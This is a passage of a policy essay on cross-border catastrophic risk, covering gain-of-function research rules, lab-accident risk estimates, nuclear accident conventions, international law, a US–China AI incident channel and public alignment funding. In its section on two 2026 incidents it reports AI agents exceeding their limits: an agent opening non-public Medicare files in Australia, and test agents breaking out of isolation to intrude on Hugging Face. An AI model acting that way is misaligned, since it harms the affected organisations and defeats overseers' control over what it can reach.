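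Private laboratories are the main gap. An institution that takes any federal money for life sciences must check all its research against the definitions and report dangerous projects paid for by others. A company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would take a new statute. In his order, Trump had asked for a legislative proposal within 180 days, but in mid-November the law firm Jones Day (2026) was still describing rules for private research as something for a working group to explore. American law requires private laboratories to register if they hold certain pathogens, but those rules mainly cover who may have the pathogens and how securely they must be kept.

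| Step | Who decides | What it covers | Private laboratories | Harm abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 dispute | Journals, on a federal board's advice | Publication of two bird flu papers | No rule | No formal test, though the feared pandemic was worldwide |
| 2014 pause | White House and funding agencies | New funding for work on three kinds of virus | Asked to stop voluntarily | Led to a study that counted deaths worldwide |
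| 2017 framework | Funding agency, after a departmental review | Enhanced pandemic pathogens | Not covered | Risks and benefits to "society", with no border |
| 2024 policy (never in force) | Researcher, institution, then funding agency | Two risk categories | Encouraged to follow it | No separate test |
| 2025 order | White House and funding agencies | Dangerous gain-of-function research, and some other research abroad | Promised a strategy | Presents the danger as one to American citizens |
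| 2026 policy | Funding agency, after review by a single body | Seven banned results, any pathogen | Encouraged, unless they take federal money | No border in the definition of harm, but its stated aim is national security |

None of these rules specifies how reviewers should weigh deaths abroad against deaths at home. Similarly, the American state laws on AI define catastrophe without regard to where it occurs but describe their purposes in local terms.

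Scientists disagree about whether the 2026 policy is too strict. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, thinks it could be too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage all research into infectious disease. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the review of borderline projects because no list could anticipate every danger.

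Excessive caution can also harm people in other countries. Huxiu reports that the 2025 order halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, well under a thousand of them Americans. If any of the halted projects would have led to better treatment, nearly all the people who would have benefited live outside the United States. This is a real example of the excessive strictness that the formula for gain and harm shares predicts.

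In July NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency set its own requirements. The policy itself gives two deadlines for agency guidance, in mid-November and mid-January 2027.

### How many people an accident might kill

The dispute has produced several estimates of the risk, which differ enormously. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby published the best known in 2014. They estimated about a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory per year, based on the record of infections in American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels. They assumed that one infection with a highly transmissible flu virus would have a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely. Multiplying the two gives about a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year a laboratory does this work. They estimated that such a pandemic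 would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The upper figure corresponds to a disease that infects a third of the world's people and kills 60% of those infected, roughly the death rate then recorded among confirmed human cases of H5N1.

Fouchier replied that his laboratory took far greater precautions. Starting from the same data, he calculated that it would cause a pandemic about once in 33 billion years. *Gain-of-Function Research* notes that this is more than twice the age of the universe. Lipsitch and Inglesby had estimated a rate 3 million to 33 million times higher.

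Both methods have weaknesses. The general record covers laboratories with fewer safeguards than Fouchier's, and it contains few infections. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counts 11 infections among 639 release reports to the CDC from 2004 to 2010, none of which led to a death or spread to anyone else. But Fouchier's result depends on multiplying the effects of many safeguards, and one careless worker or faulty procedure can defeat several at once. Relying on his estimate also requires near-certainty that his calculation is right. If there is even a 1% chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is correct, the overall probability is at least one in a million a year, or 33,000 times his estimate.

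During the pause, NIH commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in this kind of American research would cause a global pandemic. An escaped natural flu strain might kill 4 million to 80 million people. Gryphon warned that data on human error in laboratories were too poor for reliable absolute figures, and it concentrated on comparing altered strains with natural ones. The paper doubles Gryphon's probability to allow for deliberate misuse, then quadruples it on the assumption that three-quarters of such research happens outside the United States. This gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide, or one pandemic every 125 to 6,250 years.

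The next table shows expected deaths per year calculated from these figures, assuming that Americans suffer 4% of the deaths and that each life is worth the $7 million used earlier. The Gryphon rows are rough because they combine Gryphon's probabilities with its death tolls for natural strains.

| Estimate | Expected deaths a year | Loss if only Americans count | Loss if everyone counts |
|---|---|---|---|
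| Lipsitch and Inglesby, lowest, one laboratory | 200 | $56 million | $1.4 billion |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, highest, one laboratory | 1.4 million | $390 billion | $9.8 trillion |
| Fouchier, one laboratory, with 1.4 billion deaths | 0.04 | $12,000 | $300,000 |
| Gryphon, lowest, all US research | 80 | $22 million | $560 million |
| Gryphon, highest, all US research | 80,000 | $22 billion | $560 billion |

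A regulator's decision depends far more on which risk estimate it accepts than on whose deaths it counts. A regulator that accepted Fouchier's estimate would approve almost any useful experiment even if it counted all lives equally, while one that accepted Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper estimate would refuse nearly everything even if it counted only American lives. Ignoring foreigners changes the decision only for estimates between these extremes. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figures, for example, a laboratory whose work was worth $100 million a year to Americans and $500 million to the world would pass a test that counted only Americans and fail one that counted everyone.

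Small risks also accumulate. The modelling paper on routine screening reports that 14 laboratories were working on altered bird flu viruses of this kind in 2017. If each had a 0.01% to 0.1% annual risk of causing a pandemic, the chance of at least one pandemic over ten years would be between 1.4% and 13%.

*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) applies the Nuremberg Code, a set of principles for experiments on people, to this research. Under the code, the experiments would be acceptable only if their humanitarian benefits outweighed the risks and no safer method could provide those benefits. Because the code protects people of every nationality, a government that followed this standard would have to count foreign deaths.

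### Other countries, and research that crosses borders

The 2021 Global Health Security Index found that more than nine in ten of the 195 countries it scores had no specific national measures to oversee research that others could misuse. Some of these countries have general laboratory safety laws, but those laws deal more with worker safety and the handling of materials than with whether an experiment is worth a worldwide risk.

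Several countries with advanced laboratories go further than the United States by applying their laws to both private and public laboratories. Canada requires a licence for work with most human pathogens, whoever funds it, and licensed institutions must plan for research that could be misused. British law requires laboratories to notify the safety regulator of work with genetically modified organisms and to get its consent for the most dangerous kinds. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires approval or registration for higher-risk biotechnology research. It is hard to judge from abroad how strictly officials enforce these laws.

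Governments can also influence foreign laboratories by funding them, but they can do little if a laboratory stops cooperating. NIH gave grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, which passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China between 2014 and 2019. After the Covid-19 pandemic began, NIH asked for the institute's laboratory records and did not get them. The origin of the pandemic is still in dispute. The US government could cut off the money and bar the institute from future grants, but it had no right to inspect the institute.

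The 2026 policy tries to settle such questions in advance. It bars funding for life-science research in countries of concern. For research in other countries, the head of the funding agency must make sure that the foreign institution meets American safety standards. The 2024 policy had a similar ban for its two risk categories, and *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) lists the seven countries that policy named, including China, Russia and Iran. American rules thus apply to a laboratory abroad only while it accepts American money. If the funder withdraws and the work continues on other money, the United States has less influence over it and learns less about it.

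The US government has acted firmly on research in China, where an accident could reach Americans, but it still relies on encouragement alone for a privately funded laboratory in Boston. People in other countries would benefit as much from control of the Boston laboratory.

### The WHO and the Pandemic Agreement

Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, found that no international rules or guidelines existed for deciding whether a project involving such a pathogen should go ahead. The World Health Organization has since published two non-binding documents. Its 2022 framework on the responsible use of the life sciences advises governments, funders and institutions on assessing research that could be misused, and its 2024 guidance on laboratory biosecurity covers the security of materials and information. The Biological Weapons Convention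 is binding, but it concerns hostile purposes, permits peaceful research and has no inspectorate.

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Under it, countries are expected to strengthen their prevention plans, including their management of laboratory risks, to prevent accidental infections, misuse and leaks. These duties depend on each country's laws and capacity. The agreement does not define dangerous experiments, require anyone outside a country to review them, or give the WHO power to inspect laboratories. It also expressly states that the WHO has no authority over national law. Even if every country ratified the agreement, a government could still license a risky experiment after considering only its own citizens.

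The agreement is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and their benefits, and it then needs 60 ratifications. The main dispute, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, is that richer countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, which would leave poorer countries sharing their data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines. In November 2026, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gave May 2027 as the new target for finishing the annex. The United States took no part in the later negotiations and has left the WHO. After more than a year of bargaining over who gains from research, countries have agreed only loose duties on who bears its risks.

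### What carries over to AI

The American ban shows that a government may restrain dangerous research even when other countries do not, but it is weak evidence that a government would do the same for frontier AI. Halting 40 projects costs the United States little, whereas restricting frontier AI would put far more money at stake. The gains from pathogen research also spread more evenly across countries, because scientists publish most of their findings and people everywhere can benefit from better vaccines. A host country's share of the gains is therefore probably close to its share of the harm, so its regulator has little reason to be too lax.

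Funding conditions give the government power over universities that it mostly lacks over AI companies. A draft policy from NIH (2026) would extend its biosafety conditions from genetic research to laboratory work with any known or potential biological hazard at the institutions it supports. Private investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so threatening to withdraw research grants would have little effect on its developers. Government contracts give some leverage, but a company can decline them. Licensing laws like the Canadian, British and Chinese ones could avoid this problem because they bind a laboratory whoever funds it.

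Containment also differs between pathogens and AI models. Laboratories contain pathogens with filters, locked doors and a limited staff, all of which an inspector can check. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them across the world in hours, and millions of people may already use the model through the internet. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so from an environment that was supposed to isolate them. In other ways AI is easier to supervise. There are only a few frontier developers, compared with several thousand level 3 laboratories worldwide. A model also needs computers that somebody could switch off, while an escaped virus can spread from person to person.

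The method of deciding which work needs review may be more useful to AI regulators than the ban. Under both the American state AI laws and the pathogen rules, the people who want to do the work are the first to judge how dangerous it is. The 2026 policy adds random audits of researchers who claim that their work is harmless, and a review body separate from the agency that awards the funding. AI laws could adopt both measures, but neither would protect people in other countries unless reviewers had to consider harm to them. The policy does not require the review body to include or consult foreign scientists.

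The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless a country or institution of concern takes part. Without such involvement, using AI to help design a dangerous pathogen would therefore fall outside the funding ban until someone planned to make the pathogen in a federally funded laboratory. A White House group is to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap.

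## Nuclear accident conventions and cross-border AI incidents

Governments have written binding treaties on nuclear accidents, several of them in response to Chernobyl, but have accepted only loose duties to one another over laboratory accidents.

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish power station about 1,100 kilometres away. The Swedes found no leak at the station, and the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. Soviet television announced the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

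After the Chernobyl accident, governments across Europe restricted the sale of milk, vegetables and meat, and some Welsh hill farmers could not move their sheep freely until 2012. The Soviet Union paid nothing to other countries. It had joined neither of the existing treaties on nuclear liability, and it argued that radiation levels abroad had been too low to justify the precautions. West Germany, Sweden and Britain compensated their own farmers. No government brought a claim against Moscow, probably in part because several of them had reactors too and did not want to set a precedent.

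### Notice and help

Governments adopted two nuclear accident conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 26 September 1986, only five months after the Chernobyl accident. More than 120 countries now belong to each, including the United States, China and Russia.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The country responsible for the facility must immediately tell the IAEA and any country that the release may reach. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and follow up with the likely cause, the expected course of the release, the weather and its own measurements. Each member names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps its own open around the clock.

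The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident does not define the "significance" that triggers the duty to notify other countries, or set a deadline in hours, so the country with the most reason to hide an accident decides whether the duty applies. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

The Fukushima accident was a hard test of the convention. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, Japan told the IAEA the same day that it had declared a nuclear emergency, and it kept sending reports. But the agency depended on what Japan chose to share, and a week later its director general, Yukiya Amano, flew there to ask for faster and fuller information. On 4 April the plant's operator began releasing about 10,000 tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea protested that it had received no warning. In its report to the IAEA that June, Japan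 conceded that it had not notified neighbouring countries adequately.

A country can also stay silent. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of reactor fuel. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses spent fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia denied any accident. The amounts in Europe were too small to endanger health, so Russia could also have argued that the convention did not apply. As in 1986, other countries learned of the release from their own instruments.

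The second 1986 convention covers assistance. A country facing a radiation emergency can ask the IAEA or any other member for experts and equipment, even if the accident happened somewhere else. Members that are asked must promptly say what they can offer, but they don't have to offer anything. Brazil requested help under the convention in 1987, after scrap collectors in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, releasing radioactive material that killed four people.

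### Peer review

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994, is meant to prevent accidents at civilian power stations. Members must have an independent regulator, assess their plants and consult neighbouring countries that a new plant might affect. Every three years each member reports on its own record and answers written questions from the others. The members discuss the answers in closed meetings, and the only penalty for doing badly is embarrassment.

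Japan took part in these reviews for years before Fukushima. The convention requires the regulator to be effectively separate from anyone promoting nuclear power, but Japan's regulator sat inside the ministry that promoted it, and the reviews did not change that. After the accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have pushed members to upgrade old reactors. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in 2015 the members settled for a declaration without legal force.

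### Who pays

The compensation treaties are older. Western European countries agreed the Paris Convention in 1960, and the IAEA's members agreed the Vienna Convention in 1963. Both use the same few rules:

- The operator of the plant is liable even if it did nothing wrong, which lawyers call strict liability.
- Nobody else is liable, including the companies that designed and supplied the reactor.
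- The operator must carry insurance or other cover, and national law may cap what it owes.
- Only the courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened, can hear claims.
- Those courts must treat victims alike whatever their nationality or place of residence.

The last rule makes a government count foreign victims equally, though only until the money runs out. Later treaties raised the amounts and added public funds. The table gives the minimum that members must make available. Members may set higher limits, and Germany has no limit. Some sums are in special drawing rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, each worth somewhat more than a dollar.

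| Regime | Minimum for the operator or its state | Further public money | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, 1963 | $5 million in 1963 gold value | None | US, China, Japan |
| Vienna Convention, as amended in 1997 | 300 million SDR, about $400 million | None | Few members have accepted the amendment |
| Paris and Brussels conventions, as amended in 2004 | €700 million | Raises the total to €1.5 billion | Almost only Western Europe |
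| Convention on Supplementary Compensation, 1997 | 300 million SDR | A fund from all members, half of it kept for victims outside the country of the accident | About a dozen members, including the US and Japan but not China, Russia or France |

China belongs to none of the nuclear liability conventions. A reactor accident there could leave neighbouring countries with a right to early notice but, like Sweden after Chernobyl, no agreed way to claim compensation.

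The compensation available is also small compared with the damage. Because Japanese law does not cap its liability, Fukushima's operator had paid out about ¥10 trillion, or well over $60 billion, by the early 2020s, with the help of government financing. The €1.5 billion available in Western Europe would have covered less than 3% of that. The improved Paris rules, which raised compensation, came into force only in 2022, 36 years after Chernobyl. The convention on notifying other countries of accidents, which costs governments little, came into force a month after its adoption.

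### The no-harm rule

A country that has signed none of these treaties still has duties under customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding. The no-harm rule requires a state to take due care that activities on its territory do not cause significant damage in other states. The rule goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged crops and trees in Washington state. Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in this way if the damage is serious and the evidence "clear and convincing". It held Canada responsible and set limits on the smelter's emissions.

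In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths of British sailors whose ships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and so had a duty to warn shipping. This duty depends on knowledge, and a government may learn of an AI incident only when a company decides to report it.

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the no-harm rule in articles on hazardous activities. They cover any risk of significant harm abroad, including "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", a description that closely fits catastrophic AI risk. Under the articles, the state where the activity takes place must require a permit for it and assess the harm it could do to people abroad. If the assessment shows a risk, the state must tell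 the countries concerned before it gives permission, and normally wait up to six months for their reply. If they object and talks fail, the state may still permit the activity, but must take their interests into account.

The articles apply only to harm through an activity's "physical consequences". Harm from an engineered virus or a sabotaged dam would qualify, but harm from the theft of a database probably would not. The UN General Assembly has never turned the articles into a treaty, so they bind states only where they reflect customary international law.

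In its July 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice confirmed that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm is customary law and applies to emissions that mix in the atmosphere. The court called the standard of care stringent and said it includes regulating private companies. It also rejected the defence that many states contribute to the harm, because each state is responsible for its own share. A government could argue that the opinion covers only environmental harm and does not extend to AI. But *Corfu Channel* did not concern the environment, and an engineered pandemic would harm other countries at least as seriously as air pollution.

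Due diligence is a standard of conduct, so a careful state is not in breach merely because harm occurs. A host government that never asked how a frontier model might affect people abroad would probably fall short. It would be harder to condemn a government under the articles if it assessed the danger, consulted others and then accepted a 5% chance of catastrophe because its own gains were large, although few people would call that due care. The rule makes it difficult for states to ignore foreign harm but doesn't specify how much weight they must give it.

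### Is there already a duty to regulate AI?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. They note that experts disagree about the probability but generally accept that it isn't zero. Under the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing serious or irreversible harm. They also cite the right to life in human rights law, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that these rules together require governments to regulate before the danger is proven.

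If Druzin and colleagues are right, states don't need to negotiate the basic duty. But each step of their argument can be disputed, most obviously the status of the precautionary principle. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact meaning. The International Court of Justice has used precaution to help decide what due care requires, but has not clearly declared the principle binding custom in its own right. The United States has long resisted calling it a principle of law.

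The right to life is a better-established rule, but it may not help foreigners. The main treaty on it, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The UN committee that monitors the covenant reads this to include people abroad whose lives a state's activities affect directly and foreseeably. The United States rejects that reading, and China signed the covenant in 1998 but never ratified it. So in the two countries where the duty would matter most, a government could say that it owes the duty only to its own population, or does not owe it at all.

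It is also unclear what the duty would require. Precaution could justify anything from a reporting rule to a ban, and opponents of a ban can invoke it too, since delaying AI might mean losing treatments that would save lives. No court could easily settle the matter, because the United States has not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice since the 1980s, and China does not accept it either. The General Assembly could ask the court for another advisory opinion, as it did on climate change at the urging of Vanuatu and other vulnerable states.

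The paper's claim that regulators ignore the risk of extinction is less accurate now that California, New York and Illinois require companies to address loss of control. It still holds for treaties. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, adopted in May 2024 as the first binding treaty on the subject, does not specifically address the existential danger, according to Druzin and colleagues.

### Two incidents in 2026

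On 18 June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI opened non-public files on an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

The other incident was the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. As at Forsmark, the victim noticed first. But the Swedes could work out the direction of the source from the wind, and could tell from the mix of radioactive substances that it was a reactor. An intruder on a computer network leaves no evidence that reliable, and may leave false clues.

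If the United States and Australia had belonged to an AI version of the 1986 notification convention, an American law would have made OpenAI tell Washington as soon as it knew, and Washington would have told Canberra. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, a 2026 opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), suggests a reporting window of about 72 hours. That is longer than the 24 hours World Health Organization rules give governments to report an outbreak once they have assessed it as a possible international emergency. With a 72-hour window, Canberra would have known between 4 August and 3 September, depending on when in August OpenAI found out, which is one to five weeks earlier than it did.

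The treaty would not have shortened the longer delay, because between 44 and 74 of the 84 days passed before the company itself knew what its agent had done. A reactor operator has instruments that register a leak within minutes, and neighbouring countries have their own. The equivalent for AI agents would be logs that someone checks every day, so a useful treaty would have to require monitoring as well as notice.

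The Medicare incident would also probably not have triggered notice. Under a treaty that copied the 1986 wording, Washington could have decided that a few opened files had no safety significance for Australia. GCSP instead proposes a list of reportable events, including stolen model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failed biological safeguards and "behaviors outside intended limits". The last phrase would cover the Medicare incident, but also the many minor cases in which an agent does something its user did not ask for, and governments would soon stop reading the reports. A narrower trigger might be unauthorised access by an AI system to a foreign government's computers, or to services on which lives depend.

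In the Hugging Face case, both companies are American, so on 20 July nobody could have said for certain which other countries the attack affected. But developers abroad download models and software from the platform, and an intruder able to alter those files could have reached computers in dozens of countries. The 1986 convention covers releases that "may" cross a border, and an AI treaty would need the same word to cover such a case. The US government would then have had to notify many countries on 20 July, before anyone knew whether the intruders had changed anything.

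### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The closest thing to such a treaty is an agreement between the two main host countries. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and another exchange by November, according to its fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

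The US-China dialogue on AI grew out of trade talks. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice-premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. This arrangement regularly puts AI safety before senior officials, but a tariff dispute could interrupt the dialogue.

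On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither government has published the terms of the channel, so much of it cannot be compared with the nuclear convention.

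| | 1986 notification convention | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers notice | A release that may cross a border and could matter for safety there | "SI incidents", with no published definition |
| Who hears | Countries the release may reach, and the IAEA | The other government |
| How fast | "Forthwith" | No published deadline |
| What the notice contains | Time, place, nature, likely cause and expected course | Nothing published |
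| Disputes | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a member opts out | No published procedure |

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump, who had previously resisted regulation, announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

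Bessent reported one firmer result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering only a "major military operation", which is much narrower, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The White House did put in writing the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

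The formal exchange had not yet taken place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported on 21 November that the two governments had set the next session for 27 November, again within the trade talks. The November deadline produced a date, an oral understanding and a promise of guardrails, but no published rule about incidents.

Relations between the United States and China remain poor. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, and Beijing objected. Earlier hotlines between the two countries have gone unanswered during crises. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call.

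Even a perfect channel would not have helped Australia, which is not part of it. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, asked whether the dialogue was enough for global governance, said the United Nations should be the main channel. But VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", so an AI treaty with a central office like the IAEA's would have to start without strong American support.

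### Which parts of the nuclear system could work for AI

Notification is the easiest part of the nuclear conventions to copy. It requires little of the host country, leaves its licensing decisions alone and can bring warnings in return. An AI treaty would have to protect secrets more carefully than the nuclear one, because a report of how an AI agent got into a hospital's computers would also show attackers how to do it. The 1986 convention already lets a country supply information in confidence.

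The nuclear convention on assistance would suit AI too, especially its rule that a country can ask for help with an accident that began elsewhere. In the earlier example of 60 deaths in Kenya, the Kenyan police would mostly need the developer's records. A treaty could oblige the United States to answer a request for them, but the US government would first need the legal power to make a company hand them over. Sending engineers to repair damaged systems would be simpler, and developers might volunteer them to protect their reputations.

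A nuclear plant has a fixed location and one licensed operator, so it is clear which government must give notice of an accident and whom victims should sue. An American company may train an AI model in Texas and run it in a data centre in Norway for a customer in Brazil, which makes it unclear which government is responsible. A treaty on AI incidents could give the duty to notify to the developer's home country, much as shipping law looks to the country where a ship is registered. This would not work for models that anyone can download, because the developer no longer knows who is running them.

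Radiation can also be measured, so governments have a common scale for judging how serious an accident is. The nearest substitute in AI is a threshold based on computing power. GCSP points out that South Korean and Chinese documents both use a figure near 10²⁶ calculations, as the American state laws do. But that figure describes the size of a model and doesn't measure how bad an incident is.

Compensation is harder. Tran considers whether AI rules might borrow strict liability, liability confined to one party, and pooled funds. These would spare victims from proving which of several companies was at fault. Insurers have begun to test policies that cover losses from chatbots' mistakes. Governments usually have to step in for larger losses, and Tran asks what would justify using public money to cover those caused by AI, since the public benefit of private AI systems is less clear than that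 of vaccination or low-carbon power.

Caps would also weaken liability's effect on developers' choices. In the earlier example, a system carried a 5% risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe. With liability capped at €700 million, the developer's expected payment would be €35 million, against expected harm of $5 trillion. Liability capped this low would compensate the victims of a modest cyberattack but do almost nothing to make developers more careful about a catastrophe.

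A larger pool is possible. In the United States, every reactor operator must contribute after a serious accident at any plant, which makes about $16 billion available and gives each company a reason to care how the others behave. An international AI fund could base contributions on computing power, much as the supplementary nuclear fund bases them mostly on reactor capacity. On the shares of computing power given earlier, the United States would supply about $37.5 billion of a $50 billion fund and China about $7.5 billion. Such a fund could pay for the damage from a serious attack on a country's hospitals or power grid. It would cover only 0.05% of the damage from the catastrophe in the example, and contributions based on computing power alone would not fall when a developer took more care.

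The rule that only the operator is liable has a further drawback for countries that import AI. It protected American companies that sold reactors abroad, and those exports were one reason the US government wanted a worldwide liability treaty. If an AI treaty defined the "operator" as the local hospital or bank that uses a model, it would also shield the foreign developer. Importing countries would need the treaty to name the developer as the operator instead.

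## Government funding of alignment research

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, mostly requires money, whereas treaties, licensing and liability require governments to accept duties. If a team found a reliable method and published it, developers everywhere could use it, whichever country had paid for the work. One rich government could therefore fund much of this research alone, so low public spending on alignment is harder to blame on other countries than weak climate policy is.

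### One success can serve everyone

Every country has to cut its own emissions, but researchers need to discover a training method only once. AI Impacts classed the technical problem of AI safety as a best-shot good, meaning one that a single successful effort can supply for everyone. It expected governments that led AI development to make a substantial attempt at the problem unless they were racing one another.

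Blomquist and colleagues apply the best-shot label only to breakthroughs, such as those in formal verification (mathematically proving that a system meets a specification). Standards for safety assessments depend on many contributors, and monitoring is only as good as that of the least careful country. Research inputs are also less of a public good than the results, because a researcher or chip working on one project is unavailable to another.

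A second funder still raises the chance of success, because nobody knows in advance which project will succeed. Suppose each project has an independent 1% chance of a major advance. Sixty projects have a 45% chance of producing at least one, and another 60 raise it to 70%, a gain of only 25 percentage points. A government that expects others to fund the first 60 therefore has less reason to fund its own.

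A published method also helps only if developers use it. If it makes a model slower or less capable, a developer in a race may leave it out, however large the research budget. Alignment research is therefore close to a best-shot good until it is published, but after that, safety depends partly on the least careful developer.

### Public budgets

Britain has the largest public budget for which figures exist. Its science ministry, DSIT (2025), allotted £66 million for 2025/26 to the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. It planned £60 million a year after that, until 2029/30, to maintain current operations. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million without specifying the period it covers. If spread over the three financial years from April 2027, this would raise the budget to £100 million a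 year.

Only part of that money pays for alignment research. AISI also leads the Alignment Project, a grant fund solely for alignment, which started with £15 million in July 2025. By February 2026 it had £27 million for its first 60 projects, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Companies, charities and other governments supplied some of the £27 million.

Shulman and Thornley called the US National Science Foundation's $20 million of safety grants in 2023 "a promising step". Some of that money came from philanthropists. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, mainly tests models and develops standards.

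| Funder | Amount | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, AISI | £66 million, then £60 million a year | 2025/26, then to 2029/30 | Model testing, research and staff |
| UK, addition to AISI | £120 million | Announced October 2026 | Testing, research and technical standards |
| Alignment Project, led by AISI | £27 million | First round, 2025–26 | Alignment research only |
| US, CAISI | Up to $10 million | 2024 | Testing and standards |
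| US, National Science Foundation | $20 million | Programme announced in 2023 | University research on safe AI systems |
| Canada | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | A safety institute and its research |
| EU, AI Office | About €9 million | 2025 tender | Outside help in assessing dangerous capabilities |
| Singapore | S$50 million | From 2022 | A digital trust centre that became its AI safety institute |

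Japan opened an AI safety institute in 2024 and China formed an association of safety research bodies in 2025, but neither government appears to publish how much it spends on alignment research. The rows in the table may overlap, because AISI's contribution to the Alignment Project could come out of its core budget. Without the October addition, the public total is roughly $120 million a year, about two-thirds of it British. That total excludes military research and ordinary university grants, some of which support relevant work.

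Governments spend far more on other parts of AI. UKRI, Britain's main research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over the four years in which AISI's core budget is £240 million. A minister told the House of Lords of a separate £1.6 billion for Britain's own AI industry, made up of £500 million for investment in British firms and £1.1 billion for AI hardware, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

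### Comparison with the companies

Under their 2026 investment plans, the four largest American technology companies would spend the equivalent of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or about $36 million, every 26 minutes. Even a large increase in public funding would therefore be small relative to the industry's spending, but the comparison doesn't show how much funding alignment research needs. Data centres last for years and serve paying customers, whereas research grants mostly pay for people's time.

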